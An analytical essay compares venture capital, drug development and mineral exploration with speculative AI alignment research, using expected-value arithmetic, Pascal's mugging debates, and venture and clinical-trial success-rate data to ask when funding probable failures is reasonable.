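# Venture capital, drug development and mineral exploration as precedents for funding research that will probably fail

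## The argument from industries that expect to fail

Most projects in venture capital, drug development and mineral exploration fail. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, many of which never repay the money. Drug developers test many compounds for each one that reaches patients. Mineral explorers drill for deposits and usually find nothing worth mining. All of them continue because they expect the occasional success to pay for the failures.

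AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. The field includes speculative projects that even their supporters expect to fail, and critics ask why anyone should pay for them. Some defenders reply that sensible investors in venture capital, drug development and mineral exploration routinely fund projects that will probably fail. They are right about this, but how far it supports funding alignment research depends on some arithmetic and on several things that can't be calculated.

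### Expected value and the break-even probability

The expected value of a bet is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project costs $10 million and pays $1 billion if it works and nothing if it doesn't. With a 5% chance of success, the expected payoff is $50 million, five times the cost. With a 0.5% chance, it is $5 million, and a funder who made many such bets would lose about half the money they spent.

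The break-even probability is the chance of success at which the expected gain equals the cost. It is the cost divided by the payoff, so a $10 million project with a $1 billion payoff breaks even at 1%. With a 2% chance of success, the project would fail 49 times out of 50 but still be a good bet on average. If the payoff were $10 billion, the break-even probability would drop to 0.1%. Judging a bet therefore requires knowing its cost and payoff as well as its chance of success.

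*Funding Long Shots*, a study of how to finance such projects, defines a long shot as a project with low odds of success, a long wait before any cash comes in, a large upfront cost and a very large payoff relative to that cost. The result of the calculation above depends mostly on the odds and the relative payoff, though a long wait also reduces what a payoff is worth today.

Low success rates can even result from high payoffs. *Startup Success Rates Are So Low Because the Rewards Are So Large* uses the example of Y Combinator, a programme that funds very young companies. Its standard deal is $125,000 for 7% of the company, a stake worth $70 million if the company reaches a billion-dollar valuation. If half the companies reached that valuation, the average return would be 280 times the investment. More investors would then enter the market, prices would rise and the programme would accept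 weaker companies, until returns were ordinary again. On those figures, the programme would break even if about one in 560 companies (0.18%) reached a billion-dollar valuation, ignoring dilution from later funding rounds.

The post responds to someone who argued that AI safety labs are harder to build than startups and should therefore fail even more often. It replies that the startup failure rate partly reflects how much money and how many founders the potential rewards attract. The same caution applies to citing that rate in defence of alignment research, since it doesn't indicate how likely an alignment project is to work.

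### Pascal's mugging

The standard objection to betting on tiny chances of huge payoffs is called Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You don't believe the threat, but you can't be certain it's false, and however small a probability you assign to it, the stranger can name a number of lives large enough to make paying look like the better bet. Almost everyone thinks you should keep the five dollars. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that the payoff is finite, unlike the eternal reward in Pascal's wager, so the problem doesn't come from infinity. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that you should pay.

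In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews turned this reasoning against AI risk charities in an article for Vox. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10^52 human lives of a century each. Matthews wrote that giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the probability of extinction by 10^-17, which would make it a brilliant donation, or by a number with some fifty more zeros after the decimal point, which would make it worthless. He had no faith that anyone could tell which was true. *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, which defends the field, accepts that people at a conference had made this argument to him, saying the work was enormously important however small its chance of succeeding.

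In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that nobody should ever use a number like 10^-66. He combined the odds of a tornado, a meteorite, a terrorist bomb, a tied presidential election and two lottery wins for the same researcher, and got about 10^-65. A donation to a research institute is surely more likely to help than that. The comparison rules out Matthews's smaller number but doesn't establish the right one. Alexander agreed that multiplying tiny probabilities by vast payoffs is shaky reasoning, and added that the AI risk movement seldom relies on it.

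MIRI went further in *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), rejecting donations made "just in case" and saying that it would work on something else if it thought catastrophe very unlikely. It argued that disaster is probable if nobody acts. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues similarly that people reason without trouble about chances of around 1%, which is roughly the share of people with red hair.

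### The argument and its two conclusions

Set out in steps, the argument from the three industries goes like this:

1. Venture capitalists, drug developers and mineral explorers routinely pay for projects that will probably fail.
2. Doing so is reasonable, because the rare success pays enough to cover the failures.
3. So a low chance of success does not by itself make a bet unreasonable.
4. Speculative alignment research also combines a low chance of success with a very large payoff.
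5. So its low chance of success does not by itself make it unreasonable to fund.

Step 5, the modest conclusion, is hard to dispute and depends very little on the industries. If mineral explorers as a group turned out to lose money, step 2 would fail for them, but the conclusion would still hold, because one kind of profitable long shot is enough to establish step 3.

This argument rules out little. The mugger's offer also combines a low chance with a very large payoff, so step 5 still follows if we put "paying the mugger" in step 4. The modest conclusion therefore answers a critic who says "this will probably fail, so don't fund it", but not Matthews's objection. To answer Matthews, a defender has to add that the odds are of an ordinary size. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* describes the usual reply, which is to point out that 1% is very different from an astronomically small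 number, argue that expected value works fine at 1%, and then argue that AI safety work is more like the 1% case. Investing helps support the claim that expected value works at 1%, but it has no bearing on whether AI safety work is like that case.

What many defenders would like is the strong conclusion, that a particular alignment bet is as reasonable as an ordinary investment. That takes at least four more premises:

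- The chance that the money changes the outcome is above the break-even probability.
- The estimates behind that comparison deserve about as much trust as an investor's.
- The funder, alone or with others, can make enough separate bets for the average to mean something.
- The worst that can happen is losing the money.

The premise about trust faces a general difficulty. Friedman points out in *Low Probability Gambles* that maximising expected utility requires knowing both the probability and the value of each outcome, and these are hardest to know when the probability is low and the value high. He gives the example of cryonics, where estimating the chance that a frozen body will one day be revived means estimating the odds of winning a sequence of gambles. Estimating the chance that an alignment project will succeed poses the same problem.

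The comparison with investing makes the premise about the worst case the easiest to miss. A shareholder in a limited company can lose only the money invested. A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* objected that it's impossible to find a negative amount of gold, but quite possible to make a catastrophe more likely by accident, for example by setting off dangerous experiments or intensifying competition among AI labs. *Let's fund weird AI safety projects* replies that extinction is already the default outcome, so an unusual project that goes badly can't make matters much worse. That will persuade only readers who already think extinction is the default. If the risk is 10%, a project that goes badly could still reduce the 90% chance of a good outcome.

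### Who makes the argument

The full argument, covering all three industries and alignment research, is hard to find in one source but easier to reconstruct from several. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* comes closest to naming all three industries, since it discusses venture capital, prospecting for gold and the funding of vaccine research, but its subject is charitable giving in general. Its approach is similar to what the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky called hits-based giving, in which a few big successes justify many failures. Physics World's *In search of the black swans* applies the venture capitalist's tolerance of steady losses to scientific research.

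Among writers on AI safety, *Our work is low skill expression* recommends the posture of an early-stage investor: hold many bets, expect most to fail, and fund some things precisely because they sound wrong. The most direct investment comparison is Yudkowsky's, in a comment under the heading *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. He was defending a talk that had multiplied four guesses:

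- an 80% chance that AI eventually arrives
- an 80% chance that it kills everyone if it has no safeguards
- a 40% chance that people manage to build the safeguards
- a 30% chance that current work is the reason they manage

The product is a little under 8%, which the talk gave as 7%. Yudkowsky disputed the individual numbers but thought a 7% chance of a large payoff was a perfectly sane reason to act: "it's why you would do an Internet startup." He would not, however, take on a long-term project if its chance of saving the world were as low as one in 2,000.

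Robert Wiblin, best known as host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, defended AI safety research in 2015 by comparing it to basic science, campaigning for an outsider candidate and voting. He assumed a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century and a 30% chance that earlier, harder work could solve the safety problem. He also assumed that five suitable people, working on it for their whole careers, would raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. Multiplied by the 10%, this gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or 0.006% per person. Wiblin was happy for critics to attack the numbers, and some of them are now out of date. He justified the team's contribution by noting that five people would increase the effort at the time by 20%, which is no longer close to true.

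His team of five, at about one in 3,300, would fall below Yudkowsky's line, even though the whole effort, at 3%, would clear it. Wiblin had already pointed out this problem in his earlier post *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*. Under a cut-off on small probabilities, he noted, one person could have to refuse a project that a group of a hundred should pursue, because the group's joint chance is about a hundred times higher.

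Gregory Lewis would set any threshold for ignoring small probabilities far lower than Yudkowsky does. He argues that people routinely and sensibly act on risks of one in a million, so nobody should dismiss a risk at or above that level as Pascal's mugging. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance that a failure brings down a given flight is below one in a million, yet pilots rehearse for it and passengers are glad they do. In an election with more than ten million voters, a single vote has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, or less. The chance that a "planet killer" asteroid hits the Earth in a given century is something like one in a million to one in ten million, but astronomers still look for them.

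Lewis concedes that these numbers depend on how one divides up the activity. If someone fails to look before crossing a road, the risk is tiny for one crossing but not for a lifetime of them. He also allows that people may overspend on some of these precautions, but argues that one should show this by doing the calculation, not by ruling out small probabilities in advance. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that even smaller chances can be worth taking seriously if solid evidence supports them.

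None of Lewis's examples is an investment, which may make them better precedents for alignment research. A pilot's training and a citizen's vote contribute to a large joint effort, and nobody collects a dividend. But aviation has millions of flights a year from which to learn the odds, and elections happen on a schedule. Lewis shows that acting on a small probability can be reasonable, which leaves open whether anyone knows the probability for an alignment project.

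### Whose chance counts

MIRI's defence, that catastrophe is likely unless someone acts, is incomplete because the case for acting depends on the probability that you avert the disaster, not the probability of the disaster itself. Thornley (2026) illustrates this in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because the chance that paying makes any difference is minute.

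Thornley then argues that the relevant chance is respectable, because AI policy is unsettled and most people are only a few introductions away from a president or the head of a lab. That is a reason to think the chance isn't astronomically small, but it isn't enough to estimate it.

The chance that a field or a project succeeds can't substitute for it either. Suppose an alignment project costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of producing its intended result, and that such a result would have a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In the other 90% of cases, no catastrophe was coming, AI developers ignore the result, or another group would have found it anyway. A donor gives $100,000, which is 1% of the budget.

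| Question | Chance |
|---|---|
| Does the project produce its result? | 5% |
| Does the project avert a catastrophe? | 0.5% |
| Does the donor's 1% avert it, if the odds rise in step with the money? | 0.005% |
| Does the donor's 1% avert it, if someone else would have given the same sum? | 0% |

The drop from 0.5% to 0.005% does not weaken the argument, because the donor supplies a hundredth of the chance and pays a hundredth of the cost, so the ratio between them is unchanged. Yudkowsky made this point in a passage that MIRI quotes. He said that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar adds only a very small probability of success, and that this alone doesn't make the effort a Pascal's wager. Bostrom, quoted on the same page, compared working on AI risk to volunteering in a presidential campaign.

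The other two drops do matter, and they make the comparison with investors weakest. Someone who buys 1% of a startup gets 1% of the proceeds if it succeeds, whether or not another buyer was waiting for the same shares. The investor therefore needn't ask what would have happened without the money, but a donor who cares about the outcome must. One of Yudkowsky's critics made this point in the replies to his startup comparison, saying that the donation counts only if we die without this organisation and live with it.

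Estimates for a whole field also need correcting for diminishing returns. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected to dividing a 10% chance that alignment researchers avert disaster by the number of researchers. That gives the average contribution, and the next person will usually add less, because the early recruits take the most promising work. Suppose 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance between them, or 0.01% each. If the first 500 would have had an 8% chance on their own, the other 500 added two percentage points, or 0.004% each. A funder deciding whether to pay for one more researcher should use the lower figure, or an even lower one.

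So the strong conclusion needs a number that investors seldom have to work out, as well as the conditions that let investors trust the numbers they do use. Alignment research differs from the three industries in four ways that bear on those conditions:

- **Number of bets.** Investors can spread their money over many projects, while *Our work is low skill expression*, for all its enthusiasm for the venture model, concedes that humanity gets only one hand to play.
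- **Size of the payoff.** An investor's payoff is a sum of money that an accountant can check, and the value of a catastrophe averted is an estimate.
- **Speed of feedback.** A failed trial or an empty drill hole shows a funder when to stop, and an alignment project may offer no such signal for years.
- **Track record.** The three industries have decades of past projects from which to take a base rate, meaning the frequency of success among comparable attempts, and no one has yet seen alignment research avert a catastrophe, or fail to.

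## Venture capital: a few investments pay for the rest

A venture capital firm raises a fund, mostly from outside investors known as limited partners, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. Most of the money comes from endowments, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, according to *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015). The firm's own partners pick the companies and often join their boards, in return for an annual fee and a share of the profits. US startups raised $320 billion in venture capital in 2025, according to the *2026 Yearbook* of the industry's trade association (NVCA, 2026).

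A startup raises this money in rounds, usually starting with a small "seed" round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. In each round, the company sells new shares at a new price. Kyle Stanford (2026), in *Differentiating VC Returns by Series Across US Regions*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, found that about 60% of US startups that raise a first round go on to raise a second, 21% raise a fourth and 4% raise a seventh.

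Investors collect their money at the exit, when a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange. A fund traditionally has about ten years to reach an exit with all its companies. Peter Walker of Carta, a company that administers venture funds, suggests in *Most Venture Funds Will Underperform Public Markets* (2026) that 15 years may now be more realistic.

### How the returns are distributed

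In 1999 Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each invested $12.5 million in Google. By 2005 Sequoia's stake was worth more than $4 billion, about 320 times what it had paid. Other investors had turned Google down, including a partner at Bessemer Ventures who reportedly avoided the founders while visiting a friend whose garage they worked in.

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, tell this story and then measure how unusual it was. For every US startup in a commercial database that received a first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009, they divided what investors got out by what they had put in. About 55% of the startups ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and that 6% produced about half of the group's gross return.

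Kerr and colleagues had to guess some of the returns, because buyers often don't disclose what they paid and many startups survive for years without growing. They assumed that an acquisition with no reported price returned 1.5 times its cost, and that a company still listed as private but with no new funding for three years returned a quarter of its cost. They report that the results hold under a wide range of other values. But they suspect that most of the unreported acquisitions were fire sales, and their assumption counts all of these as gains, so the true share of losers was probably above 55%. An earlier study of eleven venture firms, which they cite as a check, found that 64% of investments lost money and 8% produced about 60% of the gross return.

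Newer figures are more lopsided. Stanford (2025) estimated in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* that around 80% of US venture investments return no more than their cost, and less than 5% return twenty times their cost or more. In his 2026 regional breakdown of seed deals, 85% of those in the San Francisco Bay Area returned no more than their cost, 7% returned one to five times their cost, 3% five to ten times, and just under 5% ten times or more. Bay Area seed deals as a group still returned 31% a year.

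A simple portfolio shows how a few investments can carry the others. CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026) imagines 100 investments of $1 million each:

| Number of investments | Each returns | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | nothing | $0 |
| 25 | 1.8 times | $45 million |
| 10 | 5 times | $50 million |
| 4 | 18 times | $72 million |
| 1 | 50 times | $50 million |

The total is $217 million (the post gives $260 million, which doesn't match its own figures). The best five investments return $122 million of that. The other 95 cost $95 million and return $95 million, so without the best five, the investor would only break even after a decade, before fees.

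Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan found that an aggregate portfolio of venture-backed companies returned 22% a year and beat the public markets. When they removed the best 5% of the companies, the risk-adjusted return turned negative.

### What counts as success

The single-digit success rate often quoted for venture capital is accurate if success means a hit, one of the few investments that account for most of a portfolio's value. A much larger share of investments avoid losing money.

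The investor Seth Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, published a third set of figures, which came from the venture firm Correlation Ventures and covered about 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Holloway's *Exits and Returns* quotes his results at three thresholds, which makes it possible to line them up with the others:

| Definition of success | Startups first funded 1985–2009 (Kerr and colleagues) | Financings 2004–2013 (Levine) | Bay Area seed deals (Stanford) |
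|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided a loss | 45% | 35% | 15% |
| Returned about five times or more | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Returned ten times or more | not reported | 4% | 5% |

Some of the variation comes from what each source counts. Kerr and colleagues count companies. Levine warns that his data count financings, so a company that raised four rounds appears four times. Stanford's column covers only the earliest and riskiest round.

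"Failure" is just as hard to define. Stanford reports that 37% of Bay Area seed deals fail outright, although 85% return no more than their cost. The difference is presumably companies that sold for about what investors had put in, or less. The failure rate also depends on whether one counts companies or dollars. Stanfill's earlier analysis for PitchBook, *VC Returns by Series* (2021), found that 24% of companies that raised a Series A round failed, but that they had received only 16% of the money invested at that stage.

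Success rates are also hard to judge while many investments are unfinished. Pipeline Road (2026), summarising an article in Crunchbase News, reports that about 1% of startups whose first round was $100 million or more have returned ten times the money to their first investors. But only a fifth of those roughly 200 companies had exited, so the rate among finished investments was closer to 5%. The summary also includes a forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would together roughly double the number of big winners once their investors could cash out.

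In *The Hit Rate* (AVC, 2019), the investor Fred Wilson lists several definitions of a hit rate: the share of dollars that return ten times or more, the number of investments that each repay the whole fund, the number of seed investments that become billion-dollar companies, or the number of companies that go public. He thinks it doesn't much matter which one you use. That seems fair for a firm tracking its own results, but the choice matters a great deal to someone who wants to apply the number to another field.

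A venture investment has about a 5% chance of returning at least ten times the money. If it returned exactly ten times with that probability, and otherwise nothing, investors would get back an average of 50 cents on the dollar. They can accept a 5% hit rate because some hits return far more than ten times and some of the other investments return something. An alignment project that has a 5% chance of working and is otherwise worth nothing needs a larger payoff, because it has no middling outcomes to help cover the cost.

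### Paying for a test first

Kerr and colleagues argue that a venture firm in effect runs many tests, most of which come out badly, and then puts much more money into the companies that pass. The account so far has simplified this by treating each investment as a single bet.

They illustrate this with a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. The expected payoff is $100, so the project loses $10 on average and an investor should turn it down. It would need a 1.1% chance of success to break even.

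Now add a test. It has a 10% chance of a good result, after which the project has a 10% chance of working. After a bad result, the project has no chance. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor can wait for the result before deciding whether to spend the $110:

1. After a good result, the expected payoff is 10% of $10,000, or $1,000.
2. Subtracting the $110 leaves an expected gain of $890.
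3. A good result comes one time in ten, so before the test that gain is worth $89.
4. After a bad result, the investor stops and spends nothing more.

If the test costs less than $89, the project is worth starting.

Funding a hundred such projects outright costs $11,000 and brings in $10,000 on average. If a test costs $20, an investor can test all hundred for $2,000, spend another $1,100 on the ten that pass, and still expect to bring in $10,000. On average 99 of the hundred fail either way, but with the test, 90 of those failures cost $20 each instead of $110.

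A test has to be informative as well as cheap. If half the projects passed, and passing raised the chance of success only to 2%, the test would be worth $45. If the chance stayed at 1% whatever the result, the test would be worth nothing, and paying for it would add to the loss.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use the same example with larger sums, an $11 million project that might be worth $1 billion. The test is then worth up to $8.9 million. They add that a modest fall in the price of the test can justify a much more expensive project. If the test costs $5.5 million, the plan is still worth funding when the second stage costs as much as $45 million. Their example is TerraPower, a nuclear startup that Bill Gates backed. A test reactor can cost up to $4 billion, which is far too much to spend to find out whether an untried design works. Supercomputers can now simulate the inside of a reactor, so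 investors can learn a good deal before anyone builds one.

Even experienced investors struggle to tell the winners from the losers at the start, so venture firms tie each round of funding to a milestone, such as showing that the technology works or that customers will buy it. Their contracts often let them replace the chief executive, and they can decline to invest again. At each round, they also tend to bring in a new outside investor who has no past decision to defend. Kerr and colleagues note that some of the best venture firms abandon the largest share of their projects, while large corporations often find it hard to stop a project that a manager's career depends on.

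Staging also creates what investors call financing risk. A startup that has passed its first test still needs someone to pay for the next one, and in a bad year even good companies may not find the money. This risk most affects the projects that need the most rounds, which tend to be the most experimental. Giving a company more money at the start would protect it, but would also take away some of the investor's chances to stop funding it.

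Venture capitalists therefore tolerate low odds in large part because the first steps are cheap. The comparison with venture capital works best for an alignment project that can produce an informative result early and at low cost. If a project has to run for ten years before anyone can judge it, the funder faces the original $110 deal, and the 1% chance has to justify the whole cost in advance.

### The move towards quick answers

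If cheap tests matter this much, investors should move towards companies that are cheap to test, and *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that they did. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power in small amounts, so online startups no longer had to buy servers before they knew whether anyone wanted their product. This made little difference to companies developing drugs or semiconductors, so Ewens and colleagues compared the two groups before and after 2006, using 8,961 startups that received their first funding between 2002 and 2010.

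In the industries that benefited from cloud computing, first funding rounds shrank by 15% to 27% relative to those in other industries. The total raised by companies that survived for three years or more did not change. Cloud computing had lowered the cost of testing a project without lowering the cost of the whole project.

In the industries that benefited, investors responded by nearly doubling the number of first investments they made each year. Follow-on investments did not rise to match, and investors became less likely to take a board seat. People in venture capital call this approach "spray and pray".

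In the paper's model, cheaper tests make it worthwhile to fund companies that are less likely to succeed. Suppose a first round costs $4 million, a second costs $10 million, and a company that gets through the first stage has a 40% chance of a $100 million exit. Getting through is worth $40 million minus the $10 million still to pay, or $30 million. The first round is therefore worth funding if the chance of getting through is at least 4 in 30, or 13.3%. If the first round costs $2 million, the minimum drops to 6.7%. This is the same break-even probability as before, calculated for one stage instead of the whole project.

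The startups funded after 2006 fit this account. In the industries that benefited, founders were younger and less experienced, and more of the companies failed. But those that raised a second round had gained nearly 20% more value since the first than similar companies in other industries. Ewens and colleagues take this as evidence that investors were funding more long shots rather than just worse companies. Passing a first test raises investors' estimate of a company's value more when they expected it to fail.

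In the slower industries, which cloud computing didn't help, first financings rose from about 350 to 450 a year. In the industries it did help, they rose from about 375 to more than 700, so the slower industries' share of the total fell from about 48% to 39%.

Renewable energy production did worse. Kerr and colleagues describe a short period in which venture capitalists invested heavily in biofuels and solar power, learned how hard it was, and largely stopped. Within clean energy, they moved to efficiency, smart grids and other software. A new way of making fuel has to work in a large plant before anyone knows whether it can compete on cost, so there is no cheap first test. The world still needed clean energy, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf observe that investors drift towards whatever is cheap to test, regardless of where new ideas are most needed.

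Biotechnology is also slow and expensive, yet it attracts a lot of venture money. Kerr and colleagues attribute this to pharmaceutical companies, which will pay for a promising compound long before it becomes a medicine, so early investors can exit after a partial result. Clean energy has few buyers of that kind.

Venture capital therefore avoids many slow long shots, which weakens it as a precedent for funding slow research. It does fund some expensive ones. In the first three quarters of 2025, according to Stanford, the ten largest deals accounted for 39% of the money invested in US startups, and four of them totalled $77.5 billion. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were raising billions at a time. But they had already raised money in several earlier rounds, and much of the money in the largest deals came from big technology companies, not from ordinary venture funds.

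### Whether the bets pay on average

The 31% annual return on Bay Area seed deals probably overstates how profitable venture capital is, because it covers only companies whose outcome is known. It probably leaves out some failures, as Stanfill says of an earlier version of the same data, because startups that fail early seldom announce it. The economist John Cochrane identified the underlying problem, which is that outsiders learn what a startup is worth when it raises money, goes public or finds a buyer, and all three are more likely if it has done well.

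Returns to whole funds avoid much of this problem, since a fund has to account for its failures as well. The investment firm Cambridge Associates collects the accounts of more than 2,800 US venture funds and pools them as if they were one enormous fund. Cambridge Associates' *Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026) gives annual returns after fees, alongside what investors would have earned by putting the same money into a stock index on the same dates:

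| Period to March 2026 | Venture funds | Nasdaq | Russell 2000 (smaller US companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.4% | 11.6% | 4.8% |
| 10 years | 16.0% | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| 15 years | 15.6% | 15.8% | 9.1% |
| 20 years | 13.0% | 13.0% | 7.9% |
| 25 years | 9.0% | 12.1% | 9.0% |

So the hits have paid for the failures, with something left over. Whether that return is high enough depends on what investors could have earned elsewhere. Over 10, 15 and 20 years, venture funds comfortably beat smaller companies but never beat the Nasdaq by much. The Nasdaq is probably the fairer comparison. In *US Private Equity & Venture Capital Benchmark Commentary*, Sample, Carneal and Slotsky (2026) show that technology companies make up about half the value of both the index and the venture funds. They also found that venture funds beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over the 15 and 20 years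 to the end of 2025, matched it over ten, and trailed it over five and 25.

Measured returns depend heavily on the starting date. The 25-year period begins in March 2001, as the dot-com boom was collapsing. In *Private equity performance*, Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan used a different set of fund records and found that venture funds beat the stock market in the 1990s and lagged behind it in the 2000s. Ouyang and colleagues also found that returns fell after 1999.

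These averages count each dollar equally, so a few large and successful funds can pull them up. The median fund is a better guide to what a typical investor gets. In Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* (2026), the median fund from 2017 was worth 1.89 times what investors had paid in, after fees, and a fund at the 90th percentile was worth 4.08 times. For funds from 2019, the figures were 1.33 and 3.01.

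The median 2017 fund nearly doubled its investors' money in about eight years. If the average dollar was invested for six or seven of those years, the fund earned roughly 10% or 11% a year, while the S&P 500 returned almost 15% a year over the decade to the end of 2025. This rough calculation is consistent with Walker's claim that most venture funds will do worse than the public market, often by a lot. His post gives fund multiples but no index returns, so he mostly asserts the comparison rather than demonstrating it.

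Most of that 1.89 is also still on paper. A fund's reported value includes company shares it has not yet sold, priced largely on what investors paid in recent funding rounds. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026) reports that by the end of March 2026, fewer than 20% of funds from 2017 and 2018 had paid back in cash what their investors put in. Using data from the investment platform AngelList, Abe Othman found in *Fund Benchmarks* (2026) that the median 2017 fund had paid out 34 cents for each dollar invested. Its value on paper had fallen by about a quarter since early 2022.

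Sample and colleagues report that US venture funds collected $61 billion from their investors in 2025 and returned $42 billion, and that 2021 was the last year in which they returned more than they collected. The funds in the index valued their assets at $764 billion at the end of 2025. The pooled returns for recent years depend on those valuations, so part of the evidence that venture capital is profitable consists of the funds' own estimates.

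A pooled return of 9% a year over 25 years, through two crashes, supports the modest conclusion that low odds alone don't make a bet unreasonable. But a typical venture investor has probably done worse than someone who bought the index, even though venture investors can test ideas cheaply, stop funding them and keep a share of every success. A funder of alignment research who copies the industry's high failure rate shouldn't assume that high returns will follow.

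## Drug development: low odds broken into measured stages

Drug developers have an agreed definition of success, which venture capitalists lack. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) either approves a drug for a given disease or doesn't. US law has also required companies to register their trials in a public database since 2007, so a failed drug usually leaves more of a record than a failed startup.

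### What each stage tests

A new compound first goes through preclinical testing. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as ending in toxicity and efficacy tests on several animal species. About 68% of candidates pass, according to the rates used in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). Those that pass go through three phases of trials in people, and then the regulator reviews the evidence.

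In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) calculated how many programmes, each one drug tested against one disease, get through each step. He used 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023 in a database run by Citeline, a company that tracks drug trials. The trial sizes below are averages from Sertkaya and colleagues.

| Stage | What it tests | People per trial | Share that pass | Left out of 1,000 |
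|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety, traditionally in healthy volunteers | 51 | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | Whether the drug works against a particular disease | 235 | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | Whether it works in a larger group, and how it compares with alternatives | 630 | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulatory review | Whether the evidence justifies approval | none | 91.8% | 67 |

Multiplying the four rates (0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918) gives 0.067, so a programme entering Phase I has a 6.7% chance of approval. That chance rises to 14% if the programme reaches Phase II, about 50% if it reaches Phase III, and 92% if the company applies for approval. Developers spend the most on a drug in Phase III, when its odds are already close to even.

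Some drugs that fail might have worked. Filipova and colleagues found that biological problems, mostly poor efficacy or safety, accounted for about 77% of failures in trials. The rest failed for commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. Chancellor says companies often drop a drug because they no longer expect it to sell, particularly in cancer, where many firms pursue similar treatments.

### Why the estimates differ

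The most commonly quoted figure, 10%, comes from a 2014 article by Hay and colleagues, who used the same database as Chancellor and found that drugs entering Phase I had a 10.4% chance of approval. Updates in 2016 and 2021 gave 9.6% and 7.9%. Other estimates are higher. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) reported 13.8%, and *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) reported 14.3%.

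| Estimate | Chance of approval | Starting point | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chancellor | 6.7% | Phase I | Drug-disease pairs | 2014–2023 |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | 8.5% | Preclinical | Drug candidates | 2000–2018 |
| Hay and colleagues | 10.4% | Phase I | Drug-disease pairs | 2003–2011 |
| Wong and colleagues | 13.8% | Phase I | Drug-disease pairs | 2000–2015 |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 14.3% | Phase I | Drugs at 18 large companies | 2006–2022 |
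| Wong and colleagues | 21.6% | Phase I | Each drug's lead disease only | 2000–2015 |

The 8.5% chance is easy to misread because it is measured from before the animal tests. The same rates imply a 12.5% chance from Phase I, which is higher than Hay's figure.

The success rate also depends on what researchers count. If a company tests one drug against four diseases and wins approval for one of them, the success rate is 25% per drug-disease pair but 100% per drug. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted drugs and found 274 approvals for 2,092 active ingredients, or 13.1%. Their 14.3% figure is the average of the companies' rates, which ranged from 8% to 23%, and gives each company equal weight regardless of size.

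The largest difference comes from how researchers handle gaps in the records. Sometimes a database shows a Phase I trial and a Phase III trial of the same drug but no Phase II trial. Wong and colleagues assumed that the missing trial had taken place and succeeded, since the drug had reached Phase III. They then followed each programme from start to finish and got a success rate of 13.8%. The more common method is to calculate a pass rate for each phase from the recorded moves alone, then multiply the rates. On the same data, it gave 6.9%. Chancellor's 6.7% also comes from multiplying phase rates, so it may be too low if his database is missing many successful trials.

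Studies of success rates also need a rule for counting unfinished programmes. Wong and colleagues left out programmes still in progress, but counted a programme as terminated if nothing had followed within 360 days of a Phase I trial, 540 days of Phase II or 900 days of Phase III. Schuhmacher and colleagues couldn't correct for trials still running in 2022, so some of the drugs they counted as unapproved may still be approved.

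The odds also seem to have got worse. In Chancellor's data, the Phase I pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. He explains that companies now look for early signs of efficacy in Phase I and drop weak drugs sooner. That can't be the only reason, because dropping weak drugs sooner should have raised the pass rates for Phases II and III, and those fell too. The odds have worsened partly because companies have moved towards cancer, where the chance of approval from Phase I is 4.7%, compared with 19.1% for blood diseases. Chancellor adds that a falling rate may be a sign of ambition, because the safest drug to develop is a near copy of an existing one.

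Over a longer period, the odds have been fairly stable. Filipova and colleagues collected failure rates from 25 published papers and found averages of 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. Several of the researchers work for organisations that oppose animal testing or sell alternatives to it, but the rates come from other people's research.

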